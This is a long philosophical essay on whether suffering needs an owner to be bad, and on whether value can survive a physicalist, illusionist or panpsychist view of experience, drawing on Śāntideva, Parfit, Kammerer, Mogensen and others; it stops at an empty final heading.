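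Siderits also thinks that Williams wants pain to be both basic and in need of an owner, and that neither of Williams's descriptions of pain makes it both. Williams writes that a pain's existence is its hurting, but he also describes pain by what it does for an organism, such as getting its attention and making it act. If pain is whatever does this job, it needs an organism, but facts about the organism's nervous system explain the pain completely, so it is no more basic than persons are. If pain is just the hurting, it can be basic, but Siderits sees nothing in the hurting that requires an owner.

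That last step is too quick. Zahavi and Strawson think that every experience is present to someone, so they would say that hurting has to be hurting for somebody. But Strawson's thin subject is too short-lived to be much use to an egoist, because the subject of the cook's pain next week will be as distinct from the cook's subject today as the waiter's is. Śāntideva could accept owners of this kind and change premise 2 to say that no owner outlasts its experience.

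### Why prevent it?

Harris grants that ownerless pain is possible and asks why anyone should prevent it. Most people believe that they should relieve other people's suffering when this doesn't demand too much of them, and that there is nothing wrong with giving their own welfare some priority. Śāntideva uses the absence of a self to undermine the second belief. But people probably came to believe that they should relieve suffering by thinking about persons who persist over time. If the absence of a self undermines the second belief, it may also undermine the first, and a reader could conclude that no suffering matters.

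Śāntideva could reply that close ties of memory and causation give the cook a reason to care about next week's pain. But these ties are closer within one life than between two, so they also give him a reason to care more about his own pain than about the waiter's. Harris calls this Śāntideva's dilemma, because rejecting the ties as a reason to care leads to apathy, while accepting them leads to egoism.

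Siderits tries to avoid the problem by treating the idea of a person as a tool. A child who hears "You'll be sorry tomorrow" doesn't care, so adults have to teach the child to identify with whoever will be sorry. The lesson is worth teaching because it reduces suffering, since people are usually well placed to prevent their own future pain, for example by looking after their teeth. When somebody could prevent more suffering by helping a stranger, the same reason favours helping the stranger. This answers egoism, but it assumes that suffering matters, so it can't persuade someone who has become apathetic. Siderits answers the apathetic person by saying that it would be absurd if no pain were bad.

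Harris is less sure. He imagines a world where suffering exists only in mental flashes unconnected with any other mental event, and he has no intuition about whether anybody ought to remove it. But the flashes are very short as well as ownerless, and their shortness may explain why he has no intuition. Piotr's nightly hour in Pure Suffering is almost as isolated, and most people find it terrible. If one of Harris's flashes lasted an hour, with each moment of agony leading to the next, it would probably seem terrible too. However, it is hard to imagine that hour without also imagining somebody in it, and few people could be sure they had done so.

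### A person without a self

According to Carpenter's *Persons Keeping Their Karma Together*, nearly a quarter of the Buddhist monks in India in the seventh century held that persons are real, and not merely a useful fiction, even though selves are not real. The largest school to teach this was the Sāṁmitīyas. Much of the evidence about their view comes from its opponents, and the main texts by its supporters survive only in Chinese translation, so any account of their reasons is partly a reconstruction.

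Causal connections alone don't show where one person ends and another begins. Suppose Devadatta insults Yajñadatta, who hears him and punches him in the face. The insult causes the hearing, and the hearing leads to the pain, but the hearing belongs to Yajñadatta and the pain to Devadatta. The philosopher Vasubandhu held that people group events into persons because it is convenient. Carpenter objects that things are convenient only for some purpose, and that most purposes presuppose persons. A king may find it convenient to treat a monk as one person because he wants to meet him. But the king could hardly want this unless he already thought of himself as someone who would be at the meeting.

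Carpenter (2016), in *The Sāṁmitīyas and the Case of the Missing Who*, argues that the Sāṁmitīyas therefore held that some events really belong together without belonging to an owner. The pieces of a torn letter are a rough comparison. They belong together whatever anyone wants to do with them, but no extra piece owns the rest.

Siderits draws the boundaries without first assuming persons, by grouping as many events as possible while keeping the causal connections among them as dense as possible. If the cook sneezes and startles the waiter, the sneeze belongs with the cook's relief rather than the waiter's alarm, because the two men will soon walk apart and stop affecting each other. Siderits thinks the rule is worth adopting because persons who can examine and control themselves are good at reducing suffering. Carpenter doubts this, since Buddhists also regard thinking in terms of persons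 as an obstacle to ending suffering. In any case, if the connections are denser within a life than between lives, the Sāṁmitīyas have most of what they wanted.

Carpenter writes about responsibility, and why it is fair to punish the murderer and not somebody else. But the Sāṁmitīyas' view also blocks the step from premise 2 to premise 3 in Śāntideva's argument. Suffering could have no owner and still come in real groups, so that the cook's pain belonged with the cook's memories and not with the waiter's. "Mine" would then mark a real difference. It is harder to see why that difference should make a pain better or worse, since a pain hurts just as much whichever set of memories it belongs with. A Sāṁmitīya could therefore accept premise 5 and care equally about everyone, but would need a reason other than that nothing separates one person's suffering from another's.

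### Parfit's route

The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defended reductionism about persons, the view that a person's identity over time consists only in more particular facts, such as the continuity of a brain, memories and character. One can describe these facts without assuming that they all belong to one person.

In one of his arguments, Parfit imagines that surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and that two people wake up with the man's memories and character. The man can't be both of them, because they are two people and he is one. There is also no reason why he should be one and not the other, so Parfit concluded that he is neither. But if only one half had survived, everyone would have said that the man had lived through the operation. His relation to each survivor is just as good when there are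 two, so he seems to have lost nothing important. Parfit inferred that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which comes in degrees, and not identity. Williams treats the possibility of such a division as a reason to reject reductionism, but Siderits sees nothing absurd in it.

In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked why, if a person is only a series of feelings, as Hume held, one part of the series should care more about another part than about a different series. The website Vaccha points out that Parfit quotes this question and builds on it. If the boundary between two lives is not very deep, it may matter less whose life a pain occurs in and more how much pain there is. But Parfit doesn't claim that reductionism forces this conclusion. Harris notes that Parfit thought it defensible to hold either that reductionists have no special reason to care about their own futures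 or that psychological connection still gives them one.

Susan Wolf replied that reductionism has no such moral consequences. People value their friends for what those friends are like, not because they believe persons are among the basic ingredients of the world. Learning that a friend consists of connected events needn't change this, just as learning that a cathedral consists of stones needn't make anyone value it less. Harris (2018) judges that Wolf's reply probably works against Parfit, but argues that Buddhist claims about impermanence and suffering provide an answer to it.

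### Ten units of pain for fifteen of benefit

Suppose that cleaning the cook's burn causes him 10 units of pain now and spares him 15 units later. The balance is:

−10 + 15 = +5

Now suppose a hospital tests a new dressing on the cook. The test causes him 10 units of pain and does him no good, but it spares the waiter 15, so the balance is again +5. Anyone who thinks only the total matters has to treat the cleaning and the test alike.

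John Rawls objected to this way of thinking in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He complained that utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest total of well-being, does not take seriously the distinction between persons. It makes sense for one person to accept a loss for the sake of a larger gain, but utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. After the cleaning, the cook is 5 units better off. But after the test, the cook is 10 units worse off and the waiter is 15 units better off. Nobody is 5 units better off, and the waiter's relief does nothing to compensate the cook.

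Parfit replied that if the unity of a life is less deep than people think, so is the separateness of two lives, and the objection should carry less weight. Suppose somebody counts a pain double when the sufferer gets nothing in return. The test then scores −20 + 15 = −5, so the hospital shouldn't run it. After reading Parfit, this person might multiply the pain by only 1.2. The test then scores −12 + 15 = +3, so it is acceptable again.

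But Parfit saw that reductionism can also give us reason to worry more about the cleaning. Suppose the cook is 20 and the benefit won't arrive until he is 80, when he will have few of the same memories or aims. The old man's comfort may not fully compensate the young man. If so, we should count the young man's pain for more than 10, even though both belong to one life. Reductionism therefore makes the cleaning and the test more alike, but it doesn't settle whether we should become more relaxed about the test or more worried about the cleaning. With thin subjects the worry would become extreme, because the subject who felt the pain would never be there to enjoy the benefit. The theory would then wrongly imply that cleaning one's own wound is like experimenting on a stranger.

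Korsgaard argued in 1989 that Parfit was wrong to treat a person as a place where experiences occur and to look for the person's unity in what connects them. She finds that unity in action. The cook has only one body, so when his desires conflict he has to decide what to do with it. In most of what he does, from making stock to having his hand cleaned, he also assumes that he will be around later to carry on. On her view, he is one person because he has to act as one, whatever the metaphysics turns out to be. Having his burn cleaned is part of his own plan, but unless he agreed to the hospital's test, he is being used for someone else's.

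In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard also questions whether what is good or bad for different creatures can be added together. If everything good is good for some creature, the cook's pain is bad for the cook and the waiter's relief is good for the waiter, but the total of +5 isn't good for any creature.

Her argument from agency barely applies to Piotr, who can't do anything during his hour and still seems to be having a terrible time. Her doubt about adding is also a problem, because if totals are good or bad for nobody, it is difficult to say why it is worse for a hundred people to burn their hands than for one. She can say that each burn is bad for the person who has it, but that wouldn't help an ambulance driver choose between a kitchen with a hundred burned people and a kitchen with one.

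The separateness of persons is an objection to trading one person's pain for another's relief. Someone could accept this objection and still believe that every pain is bad, owned or not. This position needs real boundaries between lives, but it doesn't obviously need owners. The Sāṁmitīyas' groups of events might be enough, since a benefit could compensate for a pain in the same group but not for a pain in another.

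### Good for someone, or just good

If an ownerless pain is bad but not bad for anybody, it must be bad simpliciter. Moore thought that things could be good or bad in this way. He imagined a beautiful world and a filthy one that no one would ever see, and thought it better for the beautiful one to exist. He also found the phrase "my own good" confused. A good thing can be mine, but its goodness isn't mine in the same way. So Moore has no special difficulty accepting that an ownerless pain could be bad.

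In *Good and Evil* (1956), Peter Geach attacked the idea that something can be good simpliciter, meaning good without being a good something. If something is a red car, it is red and it is a car. But a big flea isn't simply big, because it is tiny compared with a dog. Geach argued that "good" and "bad" work like "big", so that a good knife is only good *as a knife*. He thought that "event", unlike "knife", is too empty a word to set a standard, so it makes no sense to ask whether Caesar's murder was a good or bad event.

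Judith Jarvis Thomson allowed for more ways of being good than Geach did. Something can be good for a person, good at chess, good to eat or good for opening tins. But she agreed with him that whatever is good has to be good in some way, and that once we have listed those ways, there is nothing more to ask about its goodness.

Pain doesn't fit Geach's pattern very well. A bad knife is a poor example of a knife, but a bad pain is a severe one and an excellent example of a pain. So if the badness of pain isn't badness simpliciter, it is presumably badness *for* someone.

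Defenders of Moore can reply that people understand sentences like "It's bad that children suffer", and that the grammar of English adjectives can't show that a property doesn't exist. This is a reasonable reply to Geach, but Kraut's argument in *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011) doesn't depend on grammar. The cook's pain is bad for the cook, which is a reason to fetch cold water. If the pain is also bad simpliciter, there should be a second reason to fetch the water, but no one who fetches it thinks there are two reasons.

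A follower of Moore could answer that there is only one badness to count, because "bad for the cook" just means that something bad simpliciter is happening in the cook's life. Kraut's argument that badness for someone makes badness simpliciter redundant is also weaker when a pain has no owner, because the pain is then bad for no one. Kraut would say that there is no reason to do anything about such a pain.

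If Geach, Thomson and Kraut are right, premise 5 is false and a pain with no owner at all isn't bad. The cook's burn could still be bad, because an owner doesn't have to be a permanent self. It could be Bennett and Hacker's whole human being, a thin subject, or perhaps even a person in the Sāṁmitīyas' sense.

Śāntideva could also make his case without the word "bad". In verses 102 and 103 he says only that we should ward off suffering, and Geach's point about adjectives doesn't apply to a claim about what we should do. Kraut would still ask for whose sake we should ward it off.

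### An owner that the brain represents

A critic of Śāntideva might say that pain is neutral until somebody takes it to be their own. Harris gives the example of a marathon runner who enjoys exhaustion that would make most people miserable. But he doubts that this is true of every pain, since a root canal without anaesthetic seems bad however one interprets it.

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, develops a more precise version of this idea. He proposes four conditions that anything must meet in order to suffer:

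- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that the painful state seems to be its own.
- The state has negative valence, and the system wants it to end.
- The representation is transparent, so the system takes it for reality and can't distance itself from the pain.

Metzinger claims that all four conditions are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. Because they might be sufficient, he thinks we should give moral consideration to anything that meets them, including a machine.

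No self has to exist for these conditions to hold. Once the pain is part of the brain's self-model, it seems to be happening to *me*. Suffering would then always seem to have an owner, even if it had none, which may be why ownerless suffering sounds absurd. The account also fits the Buddhist teaching that belief in a self produces suffering.

Little direct evidence supports the condition about ownership. Pain asymbolia, in which people notice a harmful stimulus but don't mind it, supports the condition about valence. Testing ownership would require finding a pain that was unpleasant but seemed to belong to no one. The meditators who answered Gamma and Metzinger's questionnaire were describing pure awareness, not pain, so their reports don't provide this test.

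If Metzinger is right, his conditions partly explain what suffering is and why it is so hard to ignore, but they don't explain why it is bad. He assumes a form of negative utilitarianism, on which reducing suffering is much more important than increasing happiness, and says that he is not arguing for it. His motivation is that suffering involves an urgent need for change, while happy people seldom feel an urgent need to be happier. If the 15 units from cleaning the cook's burn were later pleasure and not relief from pain, a negative utilitarian might refuse to set them against the 10 units of pain, even within one life.

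Metzinger wants to count suffering in moments. He tried judging experience moment by moment with a group of advanced philosophy students, whose phones buzzed ten times a day for a week. Each time, they decided whether they would choose to relive, in an afterlife, the moment just before the buzz. They said yes to just under a third of the moments. Many then protested that happiness wasn't the most important thing, or that longer stretches and peak experiences counted for more. Metzinger suspects that they were explaining away bad news, though he doesn't treat this small pilot study as significant. The students may have had a point, because if a dull afternoon is worth having because it helps to complete a dissertation, its value depends on the life it belongs to, and a count of separate moments would miss that value.

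The represented owner cannot, on its own, be the "someone" for whom a pain is bad, because a representation of an owner is not itself an owner. For example, nobody is worse off when Dennett's fictional character Gilbert gets hurt.

One could say instead that the pain is bad for the organism whose brain contains the self-model. The organism is real, so this should satisfy Kraut, but it means that the pain has a real owner. The self-model then explains only how the organism comes to be bothered by the pain. Alternatively, one could say that the hurting is real even though its apparent owner isn't, and that the hurting itself is bad. This repeats premise 5, which Metzinger's conditions don't support.

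The choice between these answers could matter to a doctor. One way Metzinger considers to reduce suffering is to leave the brain's model of the organism in place but make it no longer transparent. The cook's brain would still register the burn and the frustrated wish for it to end, but none of this would seem to be happening to him. Metzinger would say that the cook was no longer suffering. If the badness of pain depends on a subject who minds it, the doctor has cured him. If it lies in the unpleasantness itself, and some of that remains, then something bad is still happening, even though the cook can no longer complain about it.

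## Whether value survives if experience is wholly physical

Suppose the badness of the cook's burn lies in its unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness is just activity in his brain. Even someone who described that activity completely would not have said that anything bad had happened, and it is hard to see how describing more neurons would change that.

The philosophy of mind has a similar gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* quotes Chalmers's point that we could explain how a brain tells things apart and reports on its own states without knowing why experience accompanies these functions. Even if we learned why, we would still have to explain value.

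### Moore's open question

Moore gave this gap its standard form in *Principia Ethica*. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether what is pleasant is good would be the same as asking whether what is pleasant is pleasant. But someone who understands both words can sensibly ask the first question and not the second. Moore thought the same argument worked for any natural property, so he concluded that goodness is a simple property that science does not study.

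The usual reply compares badness to water. Until the 1780s most chemists thought water was an element. They understood the word, and whether water was a compound was an open question for them, even though water was H₂O all along. An open question shows that we have two concepts, but both could refer to the same property, so badness could still turn out to be something in the brain.

This reply defeats the argument as Moore stated it, but the comparison has a weakness. Chemists identified water with H₂O because H₂O explained what people already knew, roughly, about water, such as that it filled rivers, froze and put out fires. It is less clear what a pattern of brain activity would have to explain for us to recognise it as badness. Explaining avoidance would not be enough, because people also avoid harmless things. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this objection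 by imagining a planet where a different natural property guides how people use the word "good". If "good" worked like "water", those people would be talking about something else, yet it seems that we and they would disagree about what is good.

Even if Moore was right, physicalists, who think that everything is physical, can still say that brain activity might ground the badness of a burn without being identical with it. Moore himself held that a thing's goodness depends on its other properties. His argument also applies to feelings, since a Stoic could grant that the burn hurts and seriously ask whether that is bad. So the argument gives no reason to think that a feeling can be bad but a physical process can't.

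### Seeing black and not seeing red

Pautz (2017), in *The Significance Argument for the Irreducibility of Consciousness*, tries to show that experience is distinct from anything physical. He starts from the relation between a person and the qualities they are conscious of, such as the red of a tomato. He thinks this relation is unlike any other, gives people reasons for their beliefs, and lets them think about red without any doubt about which colour they mean.

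Pautz argues that the most promising physical account of this relation is tracking. On this account, to be conscious of red is to be in a brain state that red things normally cause and that can shape one's beliefs. He tests it on an imaginary planet, Black-and-White Earth, where Mary looks at a black rock. The rock contains a red rock, which contains a yellow one. A very fast chemical process links the three colours, so that each outer colour depends on the one inside it. Mary's brain state therefore depends on all three, but she is conscious only of black.

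A physicalist has to pick out the exact kind of tracking that connects Mary with black. Pautz calls it tracking-17. Mary's connection with red, tracking-18, has one more causal step, and her connection with yellow, tracking-19, has one more again. His argument then runs as follows:

1. If the physical account is right, being conscious of a colour is tracking-17.
2. Tracking-17 differs from tracking-18 exactly as much as tracking-18 differs from tracking-19.
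3. So Mary's relation to black differs from her relation to red no more than her relation to red differs from her relation to yellow.
4. But Mary is conscious of black and not of the other two, so the first difference is enormous and the second is tiny.
5. So being conscious of a colour is not tracking-17.

Physicalists might answer that small differences can matter a great deal, as when a candidate wins an election by one vote. But one vote matters because it decides who takes office. Physicalists of this kind can't point to anything further that tracking-17 decides, because they hold that it *is* the consciousness and doesn't produce it.

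Physicalists have a better reply to premise 4. Pautz thinks it is as absurd to call Mary's two relations similar as it would be to call red similar to the note middle C. But Mary can compare red with middle C because she can experience both. She has no experience of her relation to the hidden red, so she is in a poor position to judge how much it resembles her relation to black. Alternatively, physicalists can reject tracking. Some think that in experience we are conscious of properties of our own brains. Pautz rejects this because experience seems to present shapes and colours out in the world, though the idea is easier to believe about pain than about seeing a tomato.

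*The Epistemic Value of Conscious Acquaintance*, a talk based on Pautz's paper, connects the "significance" in the paper's title with the value of knowing what red is like, not with moral value. But his argument has a counterpart for pain. If the hurting of a burn is a physical state, there will be other states almost exactly like it that don't hurt, and it would be odd if the first mattered enormously and the others not at all. Pautz's own alternative differs from traditional dualism. He holds that consciousness is not identical with anything physical, but allows that physical facts might ground it through special laws. On that view, a burn could hurt solely because of what happens in the brain, and we would have no more reason to doubt that the pain is bad.

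### No sharp line

The argument of Cutter (2017), in *The metaphysical implications of the moral significance of consciousness*, starts from moral importance itself. It uses a version of the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, which shrinks by one grain at a time without ever reaching a grain that makes the difference. Suppose somebody simplified the cook's brain in tiny physical steps until it was no more complex than a thermostat. In outline, the argument is this:

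1. Whether a creature is conscious makes a great moral difference.
2. If consciousness is nothing over and above physical processes, then for some creatures in the series there is no fact about whether they are conscious.
3. A great moral difference can't depend on something about which there is no fact.
4. So consciousness is something over and above physical processes.

Physicalists can reject premise 3 and say that moral importance is vague too, a position Cutter calls "coordinated deflationism". This is quite plausible for the simplified cooks, since their importance could fade along with their consciousness.

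It works less well for a problem that Birch (2022) raises. Suppose that consciousness is physical, but that nobody could work this out just by thinking about the concept. Birch argues that the concept could then refer equally well to either of two properties. One is a property of neurons that only mammals have, and the other is a more abstract way of functioning that many other animals share. An octopus with an injured arm might have the second and lack the first. Say that the injury counts for 10 if the octopus is conscious and for 0 if it isn't. Somebody who didn't know whether it was conscious might sensibly settle on 5. But on Birch's account there would be no fact about whether it was conscious. People would have to decide how to use the word "conscious", and their treatment of the octopus would depend on that decision.

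In *Ethics without sentience* (2022), Kammerer accepts much of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion to Cutter's. He is more confident of materialism than of the moral importance of consciousness, so he gives up the latter. He compares sentience, the capacity for phenomenal experience, with the will of God, which people agreed they had to obey while disagreeing widely about what it was. He also argues that if experience is not as it seems in introspection, people have less reason to trust their impression that pain is bad. Dung defends sentience against both arguments in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, and Kammerer has replied that the defence has three flaws.

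The indeterminacy argument makes the octopus's case harder to judge than the cook's. The cook has both the neural property and the functional one, so he is in pain whichever of them "pain" refers to, and a physicalist can say that his pain is definitely bad. But the physicalist can't easily say which of the two properties makes it bad, and anyone deciding how to treat the octopus needs to know that.

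### If nobody feels anything

Illusionists deny that phenomenal experience exists, so they don't have to say which physical property it is. On their view, the cook's brain misrepresents one of its own states as having a felt quality. The state is real, and so are the scream and the wish for it to stop, but the state has no felt quality. Dennett is the best-known defender of this view. Strawson complained that if Dennett is right, nobody has ever really suffered, despite torture, famine and agonising disease.

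Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks the complaint deserves an answer. His modest thesis about value is that some felt states would ground it, and his ambitious thesis is that nothing else does. Illusionists have to take a position on both, which leaves them three options.

The nihilist option is to accept the ambitious thesis. If only felt states ground value, and there are none, then nothing is good or bad. An obvious objection is that a burned hand would then be no worse than a healthy one. Nihilism is also hard to recommend, because if it is true, it is false that anybody should believe it.

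The moderate option is to accept only the modest thesis. Felt pain would have been bad because of how it felt, but other things can be bad too, perhaps including the state that people mistake for felt pain. This state is presumably less bad than felt pain would be. For the two to be equally bad, some other feature would have to add exactly as much badness as the missing feeling would have, in every case, which Kammerer thinks would be an amazing coincidence.

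How much illusionism changes our decisions depends on what else has value. Suppose that a burn seemed to have a value of −10, but without any felt quality its value is only −5. If the value of everything else also halves, no decision has to change. But suppose that the survival of an old manuscript has a value of 6 that never depended on anyone's feelings, and that somebody can save it from a fire only by burning a hand. Before illusionism, saving it had a net value of 6 − 10 = −4. Now the net value is 6 − 5 = +1, so the manuscript is worth saving despite the burn. The same reasoning could make torture or factory farming easier to justify, which few people would welcome.

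The conservative option is to deny even the modest thesis. Pain can then be as bad as people always thought, because its badness never came from a felt quality. But this implies that how it felt would not be what made Piotr's nightly hour of agony bad, which is very hard to believe. Doubting that felt pain exists doesn't make it easier to believe, just as a person who learns that a dragon was a hallucination can still be sure that a real one would be frightening. Some illusionists could go further and say that felt pain is impossible, and that there is no truth about how bad impossible things would be. They would then need an argument that something almost everyone believes in could not exist.

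Kammerer thinks the conservative's best hope is that people can't shake off the illusion. They know that their pain is bad, can't help believing that it has a felt quality, and wrongly connect the two. If so, someone fully convinced of illusionism would stop thinking that the feeling mattered. Kammerer doesn't find it obvious that this happens. He leans towards the moderate option, and suspects that a theory that changes so much in our understanding of the mind ought to change something in our understanding of value.

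### Wanting bliss to stop

On both the moderate and the conservative options, something other than feeling has to make pain bad. The leading candidate is dislike of the pain, or the frustrated desire for it to stop, understood as states a brain can have without feeling anything. Kammerer tests this idea with variations on the case of Piotr.

In Pure Zombie Suffering, Zombie Piotr is physically and functionally identical to Piotr. For an hour every night he judges that everything is awful and desperately wants it to stop, but he feels nothing. In another case, based on an idea from the philosopher Guy Kahane, Natasha has an hour of bliss each night and wants it to continue. Andrei feels exactly what Natasha feels, but his brain does exactly what Piotr's does.

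| | Feels | Has a functional desire for it |
|---|---|---|
| Piotr | Agony | To stop |
| Zombie Piotr | Nothing | To stop |
| Natasha | Bliss | To continue |
| Andrei | Bliss | To stop |

If functional dislike accounted for all the badness of pain, then Piotr, Zombie Piotr and Andrei would have equally bad nights. Kammerer cannot accept this about Andrei, who feels only bliss. He finds something bad in Zombie Piotr's hour, though less than in Piotr's. The cases suggest that dislike without feeling may be enough for some badness, but not all of it.

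Andrei's case is the more doubtful of the two. It isn't clear that an experience could be bliss if the person having it wanted above all for it to end. On Barlassina's theory, a pleasant experience is partly a command for more of itself, so Andrei's state would not be pleasant. Kammerer concedes that Andrei's case assumes more than the zombie case does, since it requires that facts about feelings do not settle facts about function. An illusionist can add that readers easily picture Andrei's bliss while forgetting that he judges it unbearable the whole time.

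Kammerer's test exposes a weakness in a popular argument for the dislike view. A masochist's pain doesn't seem bad, so people infer that other pains are bad because the sufferer dislikes them. That may well be right, but the dislike most people have in mind is itself a feeling, and an illusionist can't appeal to it.

### Desire in place of feeling

Kammerer nevertheless thinks desire is the most promising basis for value for an illusionist, and other physicalists can use it too. It explains why a burn is bad and a growing fingernail isn't, since someone with both wants only the burn to stop. It also has a practical attraction, because scientists disagree so much about which animals feel anything. Kammerer reports that some researchers therefore want animal ethics to focus for now on what animals want.

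One difficulty is that unconscious states can also frustrate desires. If something in an anaesthetised patient's brain still works like a wish for the surgeon to stop, the operation is bad for the patient in the same way as a conscious pain. Carruthers, who is not an illusionist, has defended a view of this kind and accepts that unconscious pain is more like conscious pain than people suppose.

The other difficulty is that desire seems no more determinate than feeling. *E. coli* swims towards sugar, and there may be no fact about whether it wants the sugar. Berridge's rats could "want" a reward without "liking" it. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he neither enjoys it nor sees any point in it. In one sense he wants the radios on, but if somebody unplugs one, it isn't clear that anything bad has happened to him.

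One could count only emotional desires, the kind that make a person glad when they are fulfilled. That deals with the man and his radios, but it makes the ground of value depend on emotion, and whether there can be emotion without feeling is as hard to settle as whether an octopus is in pain. It would be better to accept that desire and its moral importance both come in degrees and kinds. Kammerer himself warns against replacing sentience with another property that sorts all creatures into two classes. But a defender of feeling can accept degrees too. Desire therefore avoids indeterminacy no better than feeling does, though it has the advantage that illusionists believe it exists.

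*Consciousness ain't all that* (Levy 2024, *Neuroethics*) reaches a similar position without denying that experience exists. Levy argues that many accounts of why consciousness matters morally assume what they set out to prove, and can't explain why some conscious creatures seem to matter more than others. If a person has a higher moral status than a mouse, and both are conscious, something other than consciousness must account for the difference. Levy thinks that functional properties may give creatures their moral standing. He allows that consciousness may be enough for some moral value, but doubts that it is necessary or that it contributes very much. An illusionist can use most of this argument, though the point about species won't persuade anyone who thinks that equal pains matter equally in a mouse and a person.

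### Wronging someone who cannot be harmed

A creature may also have a claim on us that doesn't depend on its welfare. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, imagines Artemis, who could be an alien or a robot. She thinks about what she has reason to do, judges reasonably well, and acts on her judgements. Nobody has manipulated her into having her values. But she has no emotions or moods and feels no pleasure or pain.

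Mogensen argues first that nothing is good or bad for Artemis, because what is good for someone can't leave them completely cold, and everything leaves Artemis cold. His example is a lawyer who sincerely believes life in a small town would be best for him, but who turns glum and struggles to get out of bed whenever he visits one. Mogensen thinks the lawyer is mistaken about his own good. Some philosophers would reject this argument because they think knowledge is good for a person however they respond to it. Mogensen replies that Artemis might be unable to have knowledge if she had only degrees of confidence and never outright beliefs.

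Mogensen then argues that Artemis has moral standing anyway, because some of what we owe to people has nothing to do with their welfare. It is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do her good and even if she avoids meat only for the sake of animals. Doing so wrongs her because it overrides her decision about how to live. Artemis makes such decisions too, so people can presumably wrong her by overriding them. Utilitarians would reject this step, and Mogensen doesn't try to persuade them.

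Mogensen's other argument concerns Vulcans, the conscious beings without pleasure or pain that Chalmers imagined. It seems monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a juicy berry. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers holds that a being must be conscious to matter for its own sake, but needn't feel pleasure or suffering. Mogensen doubts that consciousness alone explains why killing Vulcans is wrong. As with Lennon's Sam and Kim, an animal on the sea floor whose whole mental life was one low, muffled tone would hardly seem to matter more than the unconscious organism growing next to it. The Vulcans' ability to run their own lives is a better explanation.

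But the Vulcans are conscious, so the case doesn't show that self-government would matter without consciousness. Perhaps both are needed. Mogensen leaves this possibility open, though he worries that requiring consciousness may be a kind of prejudice against the unconscious. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) proposes a theory on which having experiences is what makes something a subject of welfare. If that is right and Artemis is conscious, she has a welfare after all.

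An illusionist could find some reassurance in Mogensen's view, on which people would still have claims to respect if nobody had ever felt anything. But respect doesn't explain what is wrong with the cook's burn, because nobody overrode a decision of his when he touched the stove. Zombie Piotr makes no decisions during his hour, so if the hour is bad, something other than disrespect makes it bad.

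### Feeling at the base of nature

The opposite way to keep value in a physical world is to put experience into it from the start. Alfred North Whitehead, an English mathematician who turned to philosophy, worked out the most ambitious version in *Process and Reality* (1929). He thought the world ultimately consists of very brief events, which he called actual occasions. Each one takes in the events before it, feels them in some way, and combines them into something new. It then ends, and later events take it in.

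Whitehead used "feeling" for something much dimmer than consciousness, which he regarded as rare, so he did not mean that electrons think. But he held that every occasion responds to some of what it takes in as worth keeping and to some as worth excluding, and that it therefore has a value for itself, however slight. On this view, value never had to arise from valueless matter. In *Science and the Modern World* (1925) he had already used "value" for what an event is in itself.

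Present-day panpsychists, who think that the basic constituents of matter have experience, usually argue from the limits of physics. Physics describes what things with mass and charge do, but not what they are in themselves. The brain is the only matter we know from the inside, and we find experience there. Philip Goff and Strawson both infer that the rest of matter probably has a similar nature. Strawson regards this as the only realistic form of physicalism because it includes both physics and experience.

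If panpsychists are right, experience doesn't have to begin somewhere between a thermostat and a cook, so Cutter's puzzle is much weaker. But this doesn't answer Moore, because we can still ask whether a particle's experience is good, just as we can ask whether a person's pleasure is good. An electron's experience might also be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, like the muffled tone on the sea floor. Whitehead avoids this problem by attributing a kind of preference to every event, but there is no evidence of such a preference in physics.

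If particles do have good or bad experiences, their number becomes a problem. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If each atom had an experience one quadrillionth (10⁻¹⁵) as bad as the cook's burn, the atoms in one person who was feeling fine would together have experiences as bad as seven trillion burns. A panpsychist can reply that nothing we do makes much difference to how atoms feel, or that such tiny values don't add up. A panpsychist who gives the second reply needs to explain why small pains add up in people but not in atoms.

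The best-known objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how small subjects could combine into one large one. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard each man thinks about his word, and however close together they stand, nobody is thinking of the whole sentence. Similarly, billions of tiny subjects in the cook's brain might each feel something without anyone feeling the burn.

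Sam Coleman has argued that the difficulty is worse than that. In his example, one small subject sees only red, another sees only blue, and they combine into a large subject who sees both. The large subject sees red together with blue, while red is all there is for the first small subject. So the large subject's point of view doesn't contain either of the small ones, and it is hard to see how it could consist of them.

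In Whitehead's account, small subjects give rise to a new subject without merging. He wrote that "the many become one, and are increased by one." When a thousand occasions in the cook's brain feed into a new occasion that feels the burn, there are 1,001 subjects. Whitehead thought that a chain of these presiding occasions makes up the animal's mental life, and that it probably wanders from one part of the brain to another. A stone has no presiding occasion, so it has no experience of its own beyond what happens in its parts. This account explains how somebody can feel the burn, but it requires a single event in which everything comes together. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued that the brain contains no such event.

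Integrated information theory instead holds that a conscious whole excludes its overlapping parts, so the cook's neurons don't have experiences of their own. The theory gives a definite answer for every physical system. But Kammerer notes that it also implies some very simple networks are more conscious than a human being, which makes its measure of consciousness a strange guide to what matters.

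Hume and Śāntideva accepted that there are feelings but denied that there is a subject who has them. Most panpsychists can't do this, because they agree with Strawson that every experience must have a subject. If experience is everywhere, then so are subjects, and a cook who seemed to have no centre of experience would have trillions. This would satisfy Kraut and Korsgaard, since anything of value would be good or bad for someone. But the burn would be bad for the cook only if one of those subjects were the cook.

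Coleman's own answer is that the basic constituents of matter have qualities such as redness or painfulness but are not themselves subjects. On his view, nobody is aware of these qualities until a brain organises them in the right way. This makes the combination problem easier, because qualities have no points of view to merge. But there would then be painfulness all over the universe that nobody felt, and anyone who thinks pain is bad even without an owner would have to explain why this isn't extremely bad.

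## How value could be known by intuition

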